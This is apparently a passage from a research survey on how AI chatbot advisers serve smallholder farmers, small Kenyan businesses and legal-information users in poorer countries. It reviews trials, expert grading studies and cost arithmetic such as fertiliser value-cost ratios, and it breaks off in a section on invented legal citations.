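A family that follows an agronomist's advice can spend most of its cash months before the harvest shows whether the purchase paid off. The world has more than 570 million farms, most of them family farms of less than two hectares (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026, *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*). Chatbots for these smallholders now handle millions of questions. Most users like them, and many say they act on the advice, but there seem to be no reported results yet from randomised trials of how such chatbots affect harvests or incomes.

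### What a farm answer takes for granted

If a farmer in Malawi asks a chatbot why her maize is short and yellow, a textbook reply might tell her to send a soil sample to a laboratory, apply nitrogen fertiliser in two doses at the rate the laboratory recommends, spray a registered insecticide if she finds caterpillars, and irrigate during dry spells. This advice assumes she has access to a laboratory, a fertiliser shop, water for irrigation, and an insecticide that Malawi's regulator permits and a local dealer stocks.

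Other assumptions in the advice are harder to spot. Planting at the recommended spacing may take a machine or several days of labour. The farmer needs credit or savings to buy supplies months before the harvest. Extra maize is worth little to her unless someone nearby will pay a decent price for it. *AgriTech That Raises Farmer Incomes?* (Vota, 2026) argues that digital services have raised farmers' incomes when they brought a second buyer to the farm gate, which made buyers compete on price.

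*An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) lists several kinds of support, most of which an American farmer can count on: county extension agents (public advisers who pass research on to farmers), certified crop advisers, federal soil surveys, federal crop insurance and a credit system built for farmers. Kenya has about one public extension agent for every 5,000 farmers, while the recommended ratio is one for every 400.

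Pethe also imagines a Kenyan farmer who sends a chatbot a photo of her maize. The chatbot correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that destroys crops across Africa, but recommends a spray she can't afford. A better reply would list the options by cost, perhaps starting with picking the caterpillars off by hand, which is practical on a small plot but not on a large American farm.

### When good agronomy loses money

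Fertiliser shows most clearly how correct advice can be bad advice. Agronomists measure how well a crop responds by the extra grain per kilogram of nutrient. IFDC's *FERARI Policy Brief 11* (2023), from a fertiliser research centre, defines this as

extra grain per kg of nutrient = (Y − Y₀) / kg of nutrient

where Y is the yield with fertiliser and Y₀ is the average yield of farmers in the same district who used none. If 50 kg of nitrogen raises a farmer's harvest from 1,500 to 2,000 kg, the response is 10 kg of maize per kilogram of nitrogen. Whether that pays depends on prices. The value-cost ratio is

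(extra grain × price of grain) / cost of fertiliser

If a kilogram of nitrogen adds 10 kilograms of maize to the harvest in two places, the return can still differ because of prices. With maize at $0.20 a kilogram and nitrogen at $0.70, the ratio of the extra maize's value to the nitrogen's cost is 10 × 0.20 / 0.70, or 2.9. With maize at $0.15 and nitrogen at $1.20, as might happen in a remote village with expensive transport, the ratio is only 1.25.

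A ratio of 1.25 still looks like a 25% profit, but economists usually consider fertiliser worthwhile for smallholders only at a ratio of 2 or more, largely because the harvest may fail. The table shows what happens to a farmer who buys 50 kg of nitrogen if, to pick a round number, the fertiliser produces nothing in one season out of four:

| | Maize $0.20, nitrogen $0.70 | Maize $0.15, nitrogen $1.20 |
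|---|---|---|
| Cost of fertiliser | $35 | $60 |
| Value of extra maize in a normal season | $100 | $75 |
| Gain in a normal season | $65 | $15 |
| Loss if the harvest fails | $35 | $60 |
| Average result per season | $40 gain | $3.75 loss |

If transport adds 10% to the cost of fertiliser and interest adds 30% to that total, a farmer pays $1.43 for every dollar's worth. If one season in four fails, the extra harvest in a normal season must be worth about 1.9 times the fertiliser's price for her to break even. A minimum ratio of 2 is therefore not especially cautious, and a family that would go hungry after losing $60 might reasonably want more.

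Low returns on fertiliser are a problem in some places. *Understanding Fertilizer Effectiveness and Adoption on Maize in Zambia* estimates that, at commercial prices, the extra maize was worth less than the fertiliser on about 80% of fertilised maize fields there. Each kilogram of fertiliser added between 0 and 5.7 kg of maize, depending on the soil. (These figures aren't directly comparable with the 10 kg above, because nitrogen is only part of a bag of fertiliser.) A chatbot that recommends the standard dose to every Zambian maize farmer could make many of them poorer.

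*Mapping the risky returns to smallholder fertilizer investments in Africa* (2025) points out that most advisory tools rely on average profitability, which hides the risk that a farmer will lose money. A chatbot that learned from these tools could easily make the same mistake.

### What a soil test is worth

A soil test costs about the same for a small field as for a large one, but its benefit grows with the size of the field. Testing before buying fertiliser may therefore be less worthwhile for a poor farmer with a small field, even though soils respond very differently to fertiliser.

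Suppose half the fields in a district yield 10 extra kilograms of maize per kilogram of nitrogen and the other half yield only 2. At the first set of prices, and ignoring failed harvests, a farmer who buys 50 kg of nitrogen gains $65 on a responsive field and loses $15 on an unresponsive one. If she doesn't know which kind she has, fertilising earns her $25 on average. If she tests the soil first and fertilises only if the field is responsive, she earns an average of $32.50 before the cost of testing. Testing therefore leaves her better off only if the test and the trip to the laboratory cost less than $7.50 in total. On a farm with 100 times as much land and equally uniform soil, the limit would be $750.

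Referring a farmer to a soil laboratory can be good advice in Iowa but poor advice in Malawi, even if Malawi has a good laboratory. A smallholder could instead fertilise a few rows and compare them with the rest at harvest. This takes a season, but it costs very little and tests her own field.

### How experts rate general models

Tzachor and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models and agricultural extension services*, ran one of the first expert tests, in which ChatGPT gave technical advice for Nigerian cassava farmers. It recommended herbicides but got the timing wrong, which would have badly damaged the crop (Ambrook, *ChatGPT risks and rewards for farmers*). This agronomic error would have damaged a rich farmer's crop too, and the model is now of only historical interest.

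In *Towards Large Reasoning Models for Agriculture* (Zaremehrjerdi, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025), ten advanced agronomy graduate students at Iowa State University reviewed 200 answers by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, often spending half an hour or more on each. They marked 57 as incorrect. The most common problem, at 13.9% of those they noted, was recommending fertiliser or pesticide without a soil test. Others included ignoring costs or labour (10.9%) and suggesting outdated or banned chemicals (7.3%).

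The model didn't automatically refer farmers to a laboratory, and if anything did so too rarely by Iowa standards, much as ChatGPT often failed to mention a doctor in the four-country health study. As with the health rubrics, a reply that suits the user could score badly. For example, a reply that advises a smallholder to try a few rows first might lose marks for leaving out the laboratory.

The graders' assumptions can also affect how new models are trained. Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues used the list of errors to design an automatic filter, which removed about 13.5% of DeepSeek's 51,800 answers. They then trained small models to give farming advice using the remaining answers. If the filter rejected advice that lacked a soil test, the new models may have learned to recommend one everywhere. But the filter also checked whether advice was practical, so it may have removed some unaffordable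 recommendations.

The best-documented test in a low-income setting comes from Digital Green, a nonprofit that runs the chatbot Farmer.Chat. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, compared models' answers with facts that agronomists had checked for Bihar, a poor state in India. They broke each answer into single facts, such as one dose on one date. They then counted how many of the agronomists' facts the model included, and how many of the model's facts matched the agronomists':

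| Model | Agronomists' facts included | Model's facts that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o, further trained on the Bihar facts | 51.1% | 52.2% |

The general models' main fault was vagueness. Their advice might be to apply fertiliser appropriately, whereas an agronomist in Bihar would give the amount of urea per hectare and the days on which to apply it. Llama looks very accurate because its answers contained very little information. All of these models are now old. A fact that didn't match the agronomists' answers wasn't necessarily wrong, since they may have left it out.

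An expert's reference answer can call for more inputs than a smallholder can afford. One of the Bihar facts is that farmers should apply 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice. A model that repeats this gets full credit, but a farmer who can afford only 30 kg per hectare still doesn't know whether to spread it thinly over the whole field or fertilise half the field at the full rate.

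Agronomists working with Collis and colleagues were more positive, rating several general models very highly and finding no significant differences between them. The two results are compatible, because a short, general answer can be correct and still leave out most of what an agronomist would add.

### Inside Farmer.Chat

Farmer.Chat relies on documents that staff load into it rather than on a general model's knowledge (Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues, *Farmer.Chat*, 2024). These include research papers, government crop guides, training manuals and transcripts of farming videos. For Kenyan dairy farmers, the collection includes posters on cattle housing and a table of banned farm products. The software splits the documents into short passages and indexes them by meaning.

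When a farmer asks a question, one part of the system identifies the information needed, which may include a weather forecast or market prices. Another part finds the relevant passages. A language model then writes an answer using these passages and details about the farmer, such as crop and location. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, supplies context automatically, so the farmer doesn't have to know what to mention. Farmers who can't read can get the answer as a voice note.

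In the 2024 study, the Kenyan service had 8,805 users, who most often asked about yields, pests and weather. Besides ordinary farmers, they included government extension agents and "lead farmers" who each support 15 to 30 neighbours. An agent or lead farmer can leave out recommendations that the farmers they help can't afford, which makes an unsuitable answer less harmful.

Agronomists check some of Farmer.Chat's answers after it has given them. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues say reviewers have checked more than 25,000 questions and answers from India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. That is under 2% of the 1.5 million questions the service had received, but about a fifth of question types account for 70% of questions, so the reviewers concentrate on the common types. For the Bihar work, four experts scored each answer for accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and relevance, and rewrote it where necessary.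 They excluded any answer that recommended a banned pesticide or left out required safety instructions.

Reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses. They agreed less on choices such as whether to use organic or chemical pest control, where the right answer may depend on what the farmer can buy. Cost wasn't one of the five scores, though reviewers could have considered it under relevance. According to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*, a newer round of tests explicitly examines whether advice fits what farmers can afford, the supplies they can get and the labour they have. The results aren't out yet.

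Further training on the reviewers' answers improved GPT-4o mini. In a blind comparison, agronomists preferred the trained version to the original for 203 of 308 questions (66%). Four agronomists took part, and the review team also had four members. If these were the same people, they may have favoured a model trained on their own answers.

The quality of the training data mattered too, as it did for the Nigerian health models. When trained on about 12,000 examples checked by people, GPT-4o mini included 50% of the agronomists' facts, up from 26%. When trained on 62,000 examples that were partly machine-generated, it included only 24%. With a mixed set of 130,000 examples, it included 44%.

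Checking every answer before it reaches the farmer is safer but slower. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a Ghanaian system in which an extension officer checks the model's draft answers. Farmers strongly agreed that this made them trust the advice more, and most thought the service had saved most of their crop. But the survey covered only 36 farmers and relied on their own estimates of the benefit. It is hard to see how officers could check every draft for a service the size of Farmer.Chat, which has received more than 10 million questions, according to Devex's *AI for agriculture*.

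### Ulangizi in Malawi

Opportunity International, a microfinance organisation, built Ulangizi ("advisor" in Chichewa) to answer farmers' questions in Chichewa or English over WhatsApp, using the Malawian agriculture ministry's manuals. The organisation's *Farmers Get Agricultural Information Through Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports on a pilot with 150 users between February and April 2024.

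Most Malawian smallholders in the organisation's programme have no smartphone, and many live where the signal is weak or absent. The pilot therefore gave the chatbot mainly to farmer support agents, experienced local farmers who train others and already had phones for their work. This gave farmers access to its advice without each needing to buy a phone. The chatbot also saved the agents trips to government offices, and 76% of users said their transport costs fell.

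The Ulangizi chatbot answered 84% of about 4,000 questions, at a cost of 5 to 10 US cents each. The 84% comes from an automatic count of whether the chatbot produced an answer, so it doesn't measure how many answers were right. Almost all users (95%) considered the answers accurate, but government extension agents, who had more expertise, gave lower ratings than the farmer support agents. Opportunity International recommended an independent check of accuracy.

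Use also fell quickly. About half the trained users were still asking questions a month later, and 30% were by the end of the pilot. The voice feature was the subject of 65% of the suggestions for improvement, a serious weakness for a service meant to reach people who can't read. Some users may also have run out of questions, since farming problems are seasonal. The service has continued, and Mshale's *How AI is helping some small scale farmers weather a changing climate* (2025) describes farmers using it in southern Malawi.

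The number of questions a service handles can overstate how much farming advice it gives. India's government chatbot, Kisan e-Mitra, has handled more than 8.2 million queries from farmers, but the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* describes them as questions about benefit payments. Although answering these questions isn't farming advice, learning why a payment is late may help a farmer more than learning how much fertiliser to use.

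### Liking the advice and profiting from it

Surveys show that farmers like these services. Collis and colleagues report on more than 800 farmers in Kenya and Bihar who between them used five AI advisers, including Farmer.Chat. Researchers asked how likely they were to recommend the service, then subtracted the share of unenthusiastic users from the share of very enthusiastic ones. The score was 60, compared with 26 for other digital farm services in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. But 30% of the respondents had a university degree or other higher qualification, so they were not typical smallholders.

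Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reports that 70% of surveyed farmers said they had applied Farmer.Chat's recommendations within 30 days. Farmer.Chat was the first digital farm adviser for 73% of users. But farmers can apply advice without benefiting from it. The farmer who follows advice to buy nitrogen at a ratio of 1.25 may count as a success in the survey before she finds out that she lost money.

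In the survey of five services, half of the farmers who didn't act on the advice blamed a lack of money or necessary supplies. If that were also true of the 30% of Farmer.Chat users who hadn't applied the advice, about one user in seven would have received advice they couldn't follow. These services already had local documents, weather data and, in some cases, soil maps, but advice that suits a district can still require money or supplies that a farmer there doesn't have.

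Several randomised trials are under way:

- Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered a trial of Farmer.Chat in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, which runs until March 2027. Half the villages get the app. The main outcomes are access to advice, knowledge and farming practices, with yields and income as secondary outcomes.
- *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* covers 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria and measures fertiliser spending, yields and profit margins. All the farmers can use the AI adviser, so the trial should reveal more about how to explain risk than about whether the adviser is better than nothing.
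- *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) runs until January 2028.
- J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a Kenyan pilot that combines advice with tools for coordinating farmers and rural entrepreneurs. A later full trial will add a group that gets the advice alone, which should help show how much of any gain comes from advice.

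For now, the best evidence comes from simpler phone services. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* found that phone advice to Indian rice farmers raised harvests by up to 9% in areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather, and cut severe crop losses there by up to 21%. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues cite a Kenyan study in which text-message reminders raised sugarcane yields by 8%. A good chatbot could plausibly do as well, but it may give thousands of farmers answers that nobody has read, whereas people choose and check text messages before sending them.

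### Human advisers are often generic too

A chatbot's advice should be compared with the advice farmers actually get. Pethe recalls an Indian television programme that gave millions of people across the country the same farming tips, which few of them could act on. Government agents reach only about 10% of Indian farm households, and they are 22 times as likely to reach large farmers as those with less than a hectare. Many other farmers rely on shopkeepers, who earn money from the pesticides they recommend.

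Public extension advice often has the same faults as chatbot advice. Oyinbo and colleagues note in *Digital extension, price risk, and farm performance* that extension systems often make recommendations that ignore price risk and differences in local growing conditions. *Grounding AI in practice*, from the International Food Policy Research Institute, says that many recent AI advisory services also give generic advice. A chatbot that learns from extension manuals may be repeating the agriculture ministry's assumptions about what farmers can buy, rather than assumptions from rich countries.

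Personalised advice doesn't always raise farmers' yields or incomes. In *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories*, Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer (2024) ran a trial in 257 villages in India and Kenya over three seasons. Farmers in half the villages could send photos of their crops to human agronomists, who usually replied with advice within two days. Farmers in the other half received generic advice. The personalised advice led to modest reductions in fertiliser and pesticide use, but yields, profits and incomes were no better.

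This result casts doubt on the hope that more context will fix a chatbot's advice, because a photo of the actual field is very specific context. Part of the explanation may be that farmers who received the personalised advice didn't find it any more relevant. Farmers who read more of the messages did better whichever kind they received, though they may have been keener farmers to begin with. The agronomists may also have known a great deal about the crop but little about what the farmer could afford, which a photo of a field doesn't show.

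Specific advice may matter more for some decisions, such as fertiliser use, than for others. Gakhar, Bharti and Sahoo report in *Rice Today* that farmers in Odisha, India, who followed a tool's fertiliser advice for their own fields got 17 to 19% more rice than with traditional practices. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide, because farmers who follow such advice may differ from those who don't.

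### Local facts and the farmer's budget

This evidence does not show that a general model's default advice suits American farms better. Iowa graders counted both missing soil tests and unaffordable recommendations among DeepSeek's errors, and the Bihar test had no comparison group from a rich country. To test the first prediction properly, researchers would ask a current model the yellow-maize question for a farm in Iowa and one in Malawi, and have agronomists in each place count unaffordable advice as an error.

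The idea that advice gets worse with distance has more support, at least for some subjects. Digital Green's reviewers found that basic principles, such as the ratios of nutrients a crop needs, carry over between countries, but advice on pests, permitted pesticides and planting dates needed local experts. The right advice on rice pests, for example, differed substantially between Bihar and western Kenya. This fits the crop-breeding evidence well, but the researchers didn't measure whether a general model's errors grow as the pests differ more.

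Supplying context has the strongest evidence behind it, because further training on the Bihar facts nearly doubled how many of them GPT-4o included. But those facts are about crops and places, and half the farmers who didn't act on advice lacked money or supplies. A simple improvement would be for the chatbot to ask what a bag of fertiliser costs nearby, what maize sells for, and how much the farmer can afford to lose, then work out the value-cost ratio before recommending a dose.

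## Business advice for small firms in Kenya

A trial in Kenya measured how an AI business adviser affected small firms' revenues and profits. The latest version of the paper, published in *Management Science*, reports no clear effect on average. Firms that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while firms that had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The harm occurred even though the adviser's instructions gave it local context, describing Kenyan entrepreneurs with little money.

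### The trial

Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 business owners across Kenya for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, using a Facebook advert that didn't mention AI. The owners ran food stalls, clothes shops, farms, internet cafés and other small businesses. Their average age was 26, and 53% had finished college, so they were not typical of poor Kenyans. Their profits averaged about 19,600 shillings (roughly $120) a month.

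The study ran from May to November 2023. After three rounds of surveys, the researchers randomly chose 322 owners to get unlimited free access to the adviser over WhatsApp. The adviser ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now long out of date. The other 318 owners got links to business training guides from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. Earlier research had found that people rarely use such guides, so they served as a placebo. In four more surveys over about two months, the owners reported their revenue and profit for the past week and month.

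Otis and colleagues (2024) spent several months writing the model's instructions, with feedback from Kenyan business owners. They told it to act as an expert mentor to "Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources", use simple English, and avoid costly or high-tech solutions. They also told it to learn about the business before offering three to five strategies that were easy to carry out. They explain that, with these instructions, GPT-4 would suggest that someone who needs money ask friends and family or form a *chama*, an informal savings group, when it might otherwise recommend venture capital.

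The researchers also warned the owners that the advice could be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow.

### Who gained and who lost

After the trial began, monthly profits averaged 25,987 shillings among owners with the adviser and 25,699 among the others, a difference of about 1%. The researchers combined the four measures of revenue and profit into one index, and compared firms that had been above and below the median before the trial. The 2024 version gives these effects, in standard deviations of the index:

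| Firms | Effect of the adviser | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Below the median beforehand | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Above the median beforehand | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |

In that version, the last two effects are equivalent to a loss of about 8% for the weaker firms and a gain of about 15% for the stronger ones. The intervals run from a loss of roughly 13% to a loss of 3% for the weaker firms, and from a loss of 2% to a gain of 30% for the stronger ones. The harm is therefore better established than the benefit. This is also true in the latest version, where the p-values after correcting for multiple tests are 0.02 for the weaker firms and 0.09 for the stronger ones.

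The gap between the two groups is also unlikely to be due to chance. The latest estimate is over 0.20 standard deviations, with a corrected p-value of 0.02. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance. They had also planned comparisons by gender and by previous use of ChatGPT, and found no significant difference in either.

Two months is a short time to judge a business decision, however. An owner who pays for adverts or stocks a new product spends the money immediately but may not see the benefit until later, so some of the measured loss could be investment. The control group also wasn't free of AI, since 38% of its members already used ChatGPT at least once a week, according to the paper's appendix. (The researchers' own later article, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, gives a very different picture, in which 80% of participants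 had never used a generative AI tool.)

### Same advice, different choices

In the first version of the paper, from December 2023, Otis and colleagues suggested that the weaker firms did worse because their owners asked for help with harder problems, but they later dropped this explanation. When they sorted the questions into ten topics, from finance to livestock, the two groups' questions looked similar. The median owner sent nine messages in the weaker group and eight in the stronger one. The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict an owner's group from the messages, and it did no better than guessing.

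The adviser's replies were similar too. The median owner in each group received 15 suggestions, and replies averaged 168 words for the weaker firms and 166 for the stronger ones. The statistical model couldn't distinguish the two groups' replies either.

Owners of weaker and stronger firms then made different changes. The researchers asked everyone to describe recent changes to their business and searched the answers for certain words. Among the weaker firms, 41% of owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the adviser raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Among the stronger firms, it had no significant effect on this share. Instead, owners with the adviser used about 20% more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which suggests that their changes were more specific. One started renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé, and another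 found a way to get power during blackouts.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the harm. The researchers turned to the text only after their planned survey measures, such as management practices and innovation, showed no consistent pattern. Also, among the stronger firms without the adviser, 55% of owners mentioned discounts or advertising, slightly more than the roughly 53% among weaker firms with it. Discounts and adverts therefore can't be bad for every business. They may hurt mainly when margins are thin, or when customers don't much want the product at any price.

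One of the chats in the appendix shows how this could happen. A milk seller from the weaker group had raised prices after a supplier did, and was losing customers. The adviser's suggestions included a free litre with every ten and occasional "buy one get one free" offers, but it never asked what the seller paid or charged for milk. Suppose the seller buys milk at 50 shillings a litre and sells it at 60 (both prices are invented). Ten litres bring a profit of 100 shillings, but giving away an eleventh cuts that to 50. The seller loses 40 shillings each time a customer buys one litre and gets another free.

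The seller also tried the adviser's suggestion of adding cheese and yoghurt, but couldn't find a reliable supplier, and customers didn't like the new products. The adviser then suggested that the seller make cheese.

The owner of a fast-food stall, from the stronger group, got equally generic suggestions but objected that unusual dishes would raise prices beyond what customers could pay, and that feedback from bus passengers passing through might be unreliable. The adviser responded with cheaper options, such as affordable local ingredients and paper loyalty cards. The owner later tried a special menu and described the returns as "quite fair". Two chats can't prove a pattern, but they show that users may have to do much of the work of adapting the advice to local conditions.

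### What profits reveal

Experts grading the adviser's replies would probably have missed the harm, because both groups got similar replies. Suppose the adviser makes five suggestions, which would change an owner's profit by +15%, +5%, 0%, −5% and −10%. Their average effect is +1%, so a grader might reasonably call the list helpful. But an owner who follows only one suggestion could gain as much as 15% or lose as much as 10%, depending on which one they choose.

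Graders also can't see a business's costs. A bulk discount is cheap and simple to offer, so it meets the adviser's instructions, but whether it makes money depends on the seller's margin and on how many more customers it attracts.

Measuring an adviser's effect on profit requires a control group. Average monthly profit rose by 37% among owners with the adviser, but it also rose by 28% among those without it. A trial like this needs hundreds of firms and several months, and it still can't show which suggestion caused harm.

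### A problem for poor countries or for struggling firms?

Some of the advice looks out of place in Kenya. The adviser suggested email marketing ten times and crowdfunding 24 times, about as often as microfinance lenders. But it also recommended poultry farming and selling second-hand clothes, which are common businesses there. Its most frequent suggestions included community engagement, market research and loyalty programmes, which it could easily have given to a struggling café in Boston. Giving away milk would also lose money for a shop with thin margins in either place.

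AI models have made similar mistakes in rich countries. When Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7, now an old model, run a small vending business in its San Francisco office, the model sold some goods at a loss and gave others away, according to the article by Otis and colleagues.

Choosing among an AI's suggestions can be hard for Americans as well. *Evaluating Beyond the Screen* (Zhao, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 people in entrepreneurship programmes in Maryland as they checked business plans an AI tool had written for them. A wrong price or an invented product in such a plan could lead a lender to refuse someone a loan. Zhao and colleagues argue that entrepreneurs with few resources can find it especially demanding to check the text alone, so their participants discussed the plans in groups. The study didn't measure profits.

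The type of task may matter more than the country. Earlier experiments with AI in writing, consulting and customer support found that weaker workers gained most. Those workers could often use the model's output with little change, whereas a shop owner has to decide which problem to tackle and which of two dozen suggestions to try. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes experiments in which a large online retailer built AI into its own sales processes. Sellers didn't have to pick out the good advice themselves, and smaller and newer sellers seemed to benefit more, though the estimates are imprecise.

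In a trial with more ambitious firms, the best performers gained most. Kim, Kim and Koning's *Mapping AI into Production* (2026) studied 515 fast-growing startups around the world, all of which got AI models and technical training. Some also got case studies of how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. These startups earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others, with the largest gains at the 90th percentile and above. The trial isn't a direct comparison, because it tested help in finding uses for AI rather than AI advice, but it suggests that stronger firms can also gain the most in richer countries.

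The evidence therefore suggests that generic advice and the difficulty of choosing which advice to follow mattered more than a rich-country default. To settle the question, researchers would have to test the same adviser with struggling small firms in a rich country, which no one seems to have done. Otis and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that biases in GPT-4's training data may also have contributed.

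### Advisers since 2023

Human advisers did much better in at least one trial. *Marketing mentors helped Ugandan small businesses grow in a field experiment* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of 930 entrepreneurs, some of whom worked with volunteer marketing professionals. The mentored entrepreneurs had 51.7% higher monthly sales and 35.8% higher profits than the control group. The volunteers spent time on what the businesses sold and how they could stand out from competitors, rather than just listing discounts.

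Such mentors are scarce, while the Kenyan adviser cost only a few dollars per user. In an article from Columbia Business School, David Holtz, one of the trial's researchers, says the approach is "just a few tweaks away" from benefiting most people. He points to some evidence that human coaches can help owners use AI advice. Another possible fix is to give the model a firm's accounts, so that it can rule out a discount the owner can't afford.

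Low-cost training can also reach people without giving them a lasting benefit. *Text-message business training helped Kenyan entrepreneurs briefly, but gains faded* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a randomised study of lessons sent by text message. The lessons improved owners' knowledge and management practices at first, but these effects had disappeared a year after the launch.

Most evidence on newer AI advisers is about their use. *Africa's Informal Businesses Need an AI Dividend They Can Count* (Tsipursky, 2026) notes that by July 2026, 838 entrepreneurs had exchanged more than 64,000 messages with SABY, an ILO adviser tested mainly in Kenya. Nobody has reported how it affected their profits. SABY uses technology from MAIA, a business coach used in Peru, Panama and Colombia. Unlike the 2023 adviser, MAIA keeps a profile of each business and follows up to see what happened. MAIA's *AI business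 coaching* reports that 55% of 102 Colombian coffee farmers made changes MAIA had recommended and that the share with a registered business rose from 2% to 17%, but there was no control group.

In rural Rwanda, the charity GiveDirectly offered a chatbot to 832 people who were also receiving about $1,000 each in cash. The cash could help them act on advice they couldn't otherwise afford to follow. GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* says the recipients asked for business advice but quickly moved on to other subjects, including family conflicts.

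Better evidence may come soon. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson 2026) is a registered trial of whether a customised model can stand in for a human mentor in Kampala. For *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (2026), Cirera plans to measure sales and profits, with a final survey in 2027. A Tanzanian trial, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026), runs until the end of December. In Pakistan, J-PAL's *AI Saathi* describes a 200-person pilot of an AI adviser designed for people who can't read. One group gets business advice, another emotional support, a third both, and a fourth neither. With only 50 people in each group, the pilot could easily miss an effect as small as the one in Kenya.

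### Place and business

The Kenyan trial provides little evidence about the prediction that default behaviour suits rich countries, because the adviser had its Kenyan instructions throughout. It also doesn't test whether advice gets worse as conditions differ more from those in rich countries, because the researchers divided firms by past revenue and profit. A weak firm in central Nairobi may have better roads, power and suppliers than a strong one in a remote village.

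The result bears most directly on whether supplying context to a model helps. The instructions probably steered the adviser away from venture capital and expensive technology, though no group used GPT-4 without them for comparison. They couldn't include what the milk seller paid per litre, and the adviser didn't ask in their chat. Each owner has to supply such figures, and the owners who most need help may not know which ones matter.

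## Legal information and court use

Legal advice that is correct in one country can be wrong in another. Yellowing maize may need nitrogen in both Iowa and Malawi, but the notice a landlord must give, or the office that hears a complaint about unpaid wages, depends on the country. Law is therefore a stricter test of a model's defaults than medicine or farming. A model's training data may also include little of a poor country's law, because many statutes and judgments there are hard to find online. People also often take disputes over land, family or wages to an elder or a religious authority, whose rules may be unwritten.

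Most of the evidence comes from middle-income countries. The World Bank classifies Colombia and South Africa as upper-middle-income, and Bangladesh, India and Pakistan as lower-middle-income.

### A grass fire in KwaZulu-Natal

In *Can AI Think Like a Lawyer?*, Thaldar (2025) gave five models a story about Jacob and Maria, two neighbouring farmers in South Africa. Jacob burns off dry grass on a windy afternoon, although Maria has often warned him about his fires. Embers blow across the fence, burn part of her grazing land and injure two of her cattle. Jacob calls it an accident and refuses to pay.

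Maria might get American-style advice to photograph the fire damage, claim on her insurance, and hire a lawyer to sue for negligence, which she would have to prove. But she may not have insurance or be able to afford a lawyer. The advice may also be wrong about the burden of proof. Under South Africa's National Veld and Forest Fire Act, if a fire spreads from a landowner's property and causes damage, the court presumes the landowner was negligent unless the landowner proves otherwise. The presumption doesn't apply to members of a registered fire protection association. The Act also requires landowners to maintain firebreaks.

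A local adviser would therefore ask whether Jacob belongs to an association and whether he had a firebreak. Maria could probably prove negligence without the presumption, given the wind and her warnings, but it would matter a great deal if the fire had started at night and nobody had seen how. If the loss were small enough, the adviser might suggest a small claims court, where South African law doesn't let lawyers represent either side. If both families accepted a traditional leader's authority, they might take the dispute to him first.

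All five models recognised that Jacob could be liable, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the Act. The other four left it out even though each story named the place in South Africa where the fire happened. The models date from early 2025 and are now old.

### Whose law a model assumes

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested what happens when the user names no country. They gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese. Each model answered every prompt under several conditions, including once with no further instructions and once with an instruction to give only one answer. Combining their figures for the seven models gives these results for English:

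| Law the answer relied on | No instructions | Told to give only one answer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24% | 75% |
| Another single country or region | 5% | 17% |
| Several countries compared | 46% | under 1% |
| General principles only | 25% | 8% |

Without extra instructions, the models mostly avoided choosing a country. A developer who asks for one short answer to fit a WhatsApp message could unintentionally turn a vague reply into an American one. The effect depends on the wording, since a milder instruction to answer "directly and concisely" hardly changed the share of American answers.

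When the prompts were in Chinese, about half the answers relied on Chinese law, with or without the instruction. China is an upper-middle-income country, so the default seems to depend on the prompt's language rather than national wealth. Users in rich countries can also get answers based on American law, just as Polish users got American crisis numbers. In an older test, staff at The Open University asked chatbots typical questions from their British law clinic and found that the first answers often relied on American law without making this clear.

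Wang and Suresh's prompts were bare phrases, whereas a real message might mention a currency or a local office that reveals the country. Test designers have started to penalise answers that assume a country without saying so. One criterion in *WildSEEK* (2026) gives no credit to an answer that relies on American law when nothing in the question points to the United States, unless the answer makes clear that it is limited to American law.

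### Invented, imported and misapplied law

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* that a cited law must not only exist but also apply in the relevant country, be current, have the legal status the model gives it, and support the claim.

A model can invent local law. Asked about a garage owner who stored a customer's car, ChatGPT cited a 1908 South African case, "Pascoal v Wurdemann", that doesn't exist. Models also make up answers about the law in rich countries. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) reported that GPT-4 and other models of the time gave false answers to at least 58% of its questions about American federal cases.

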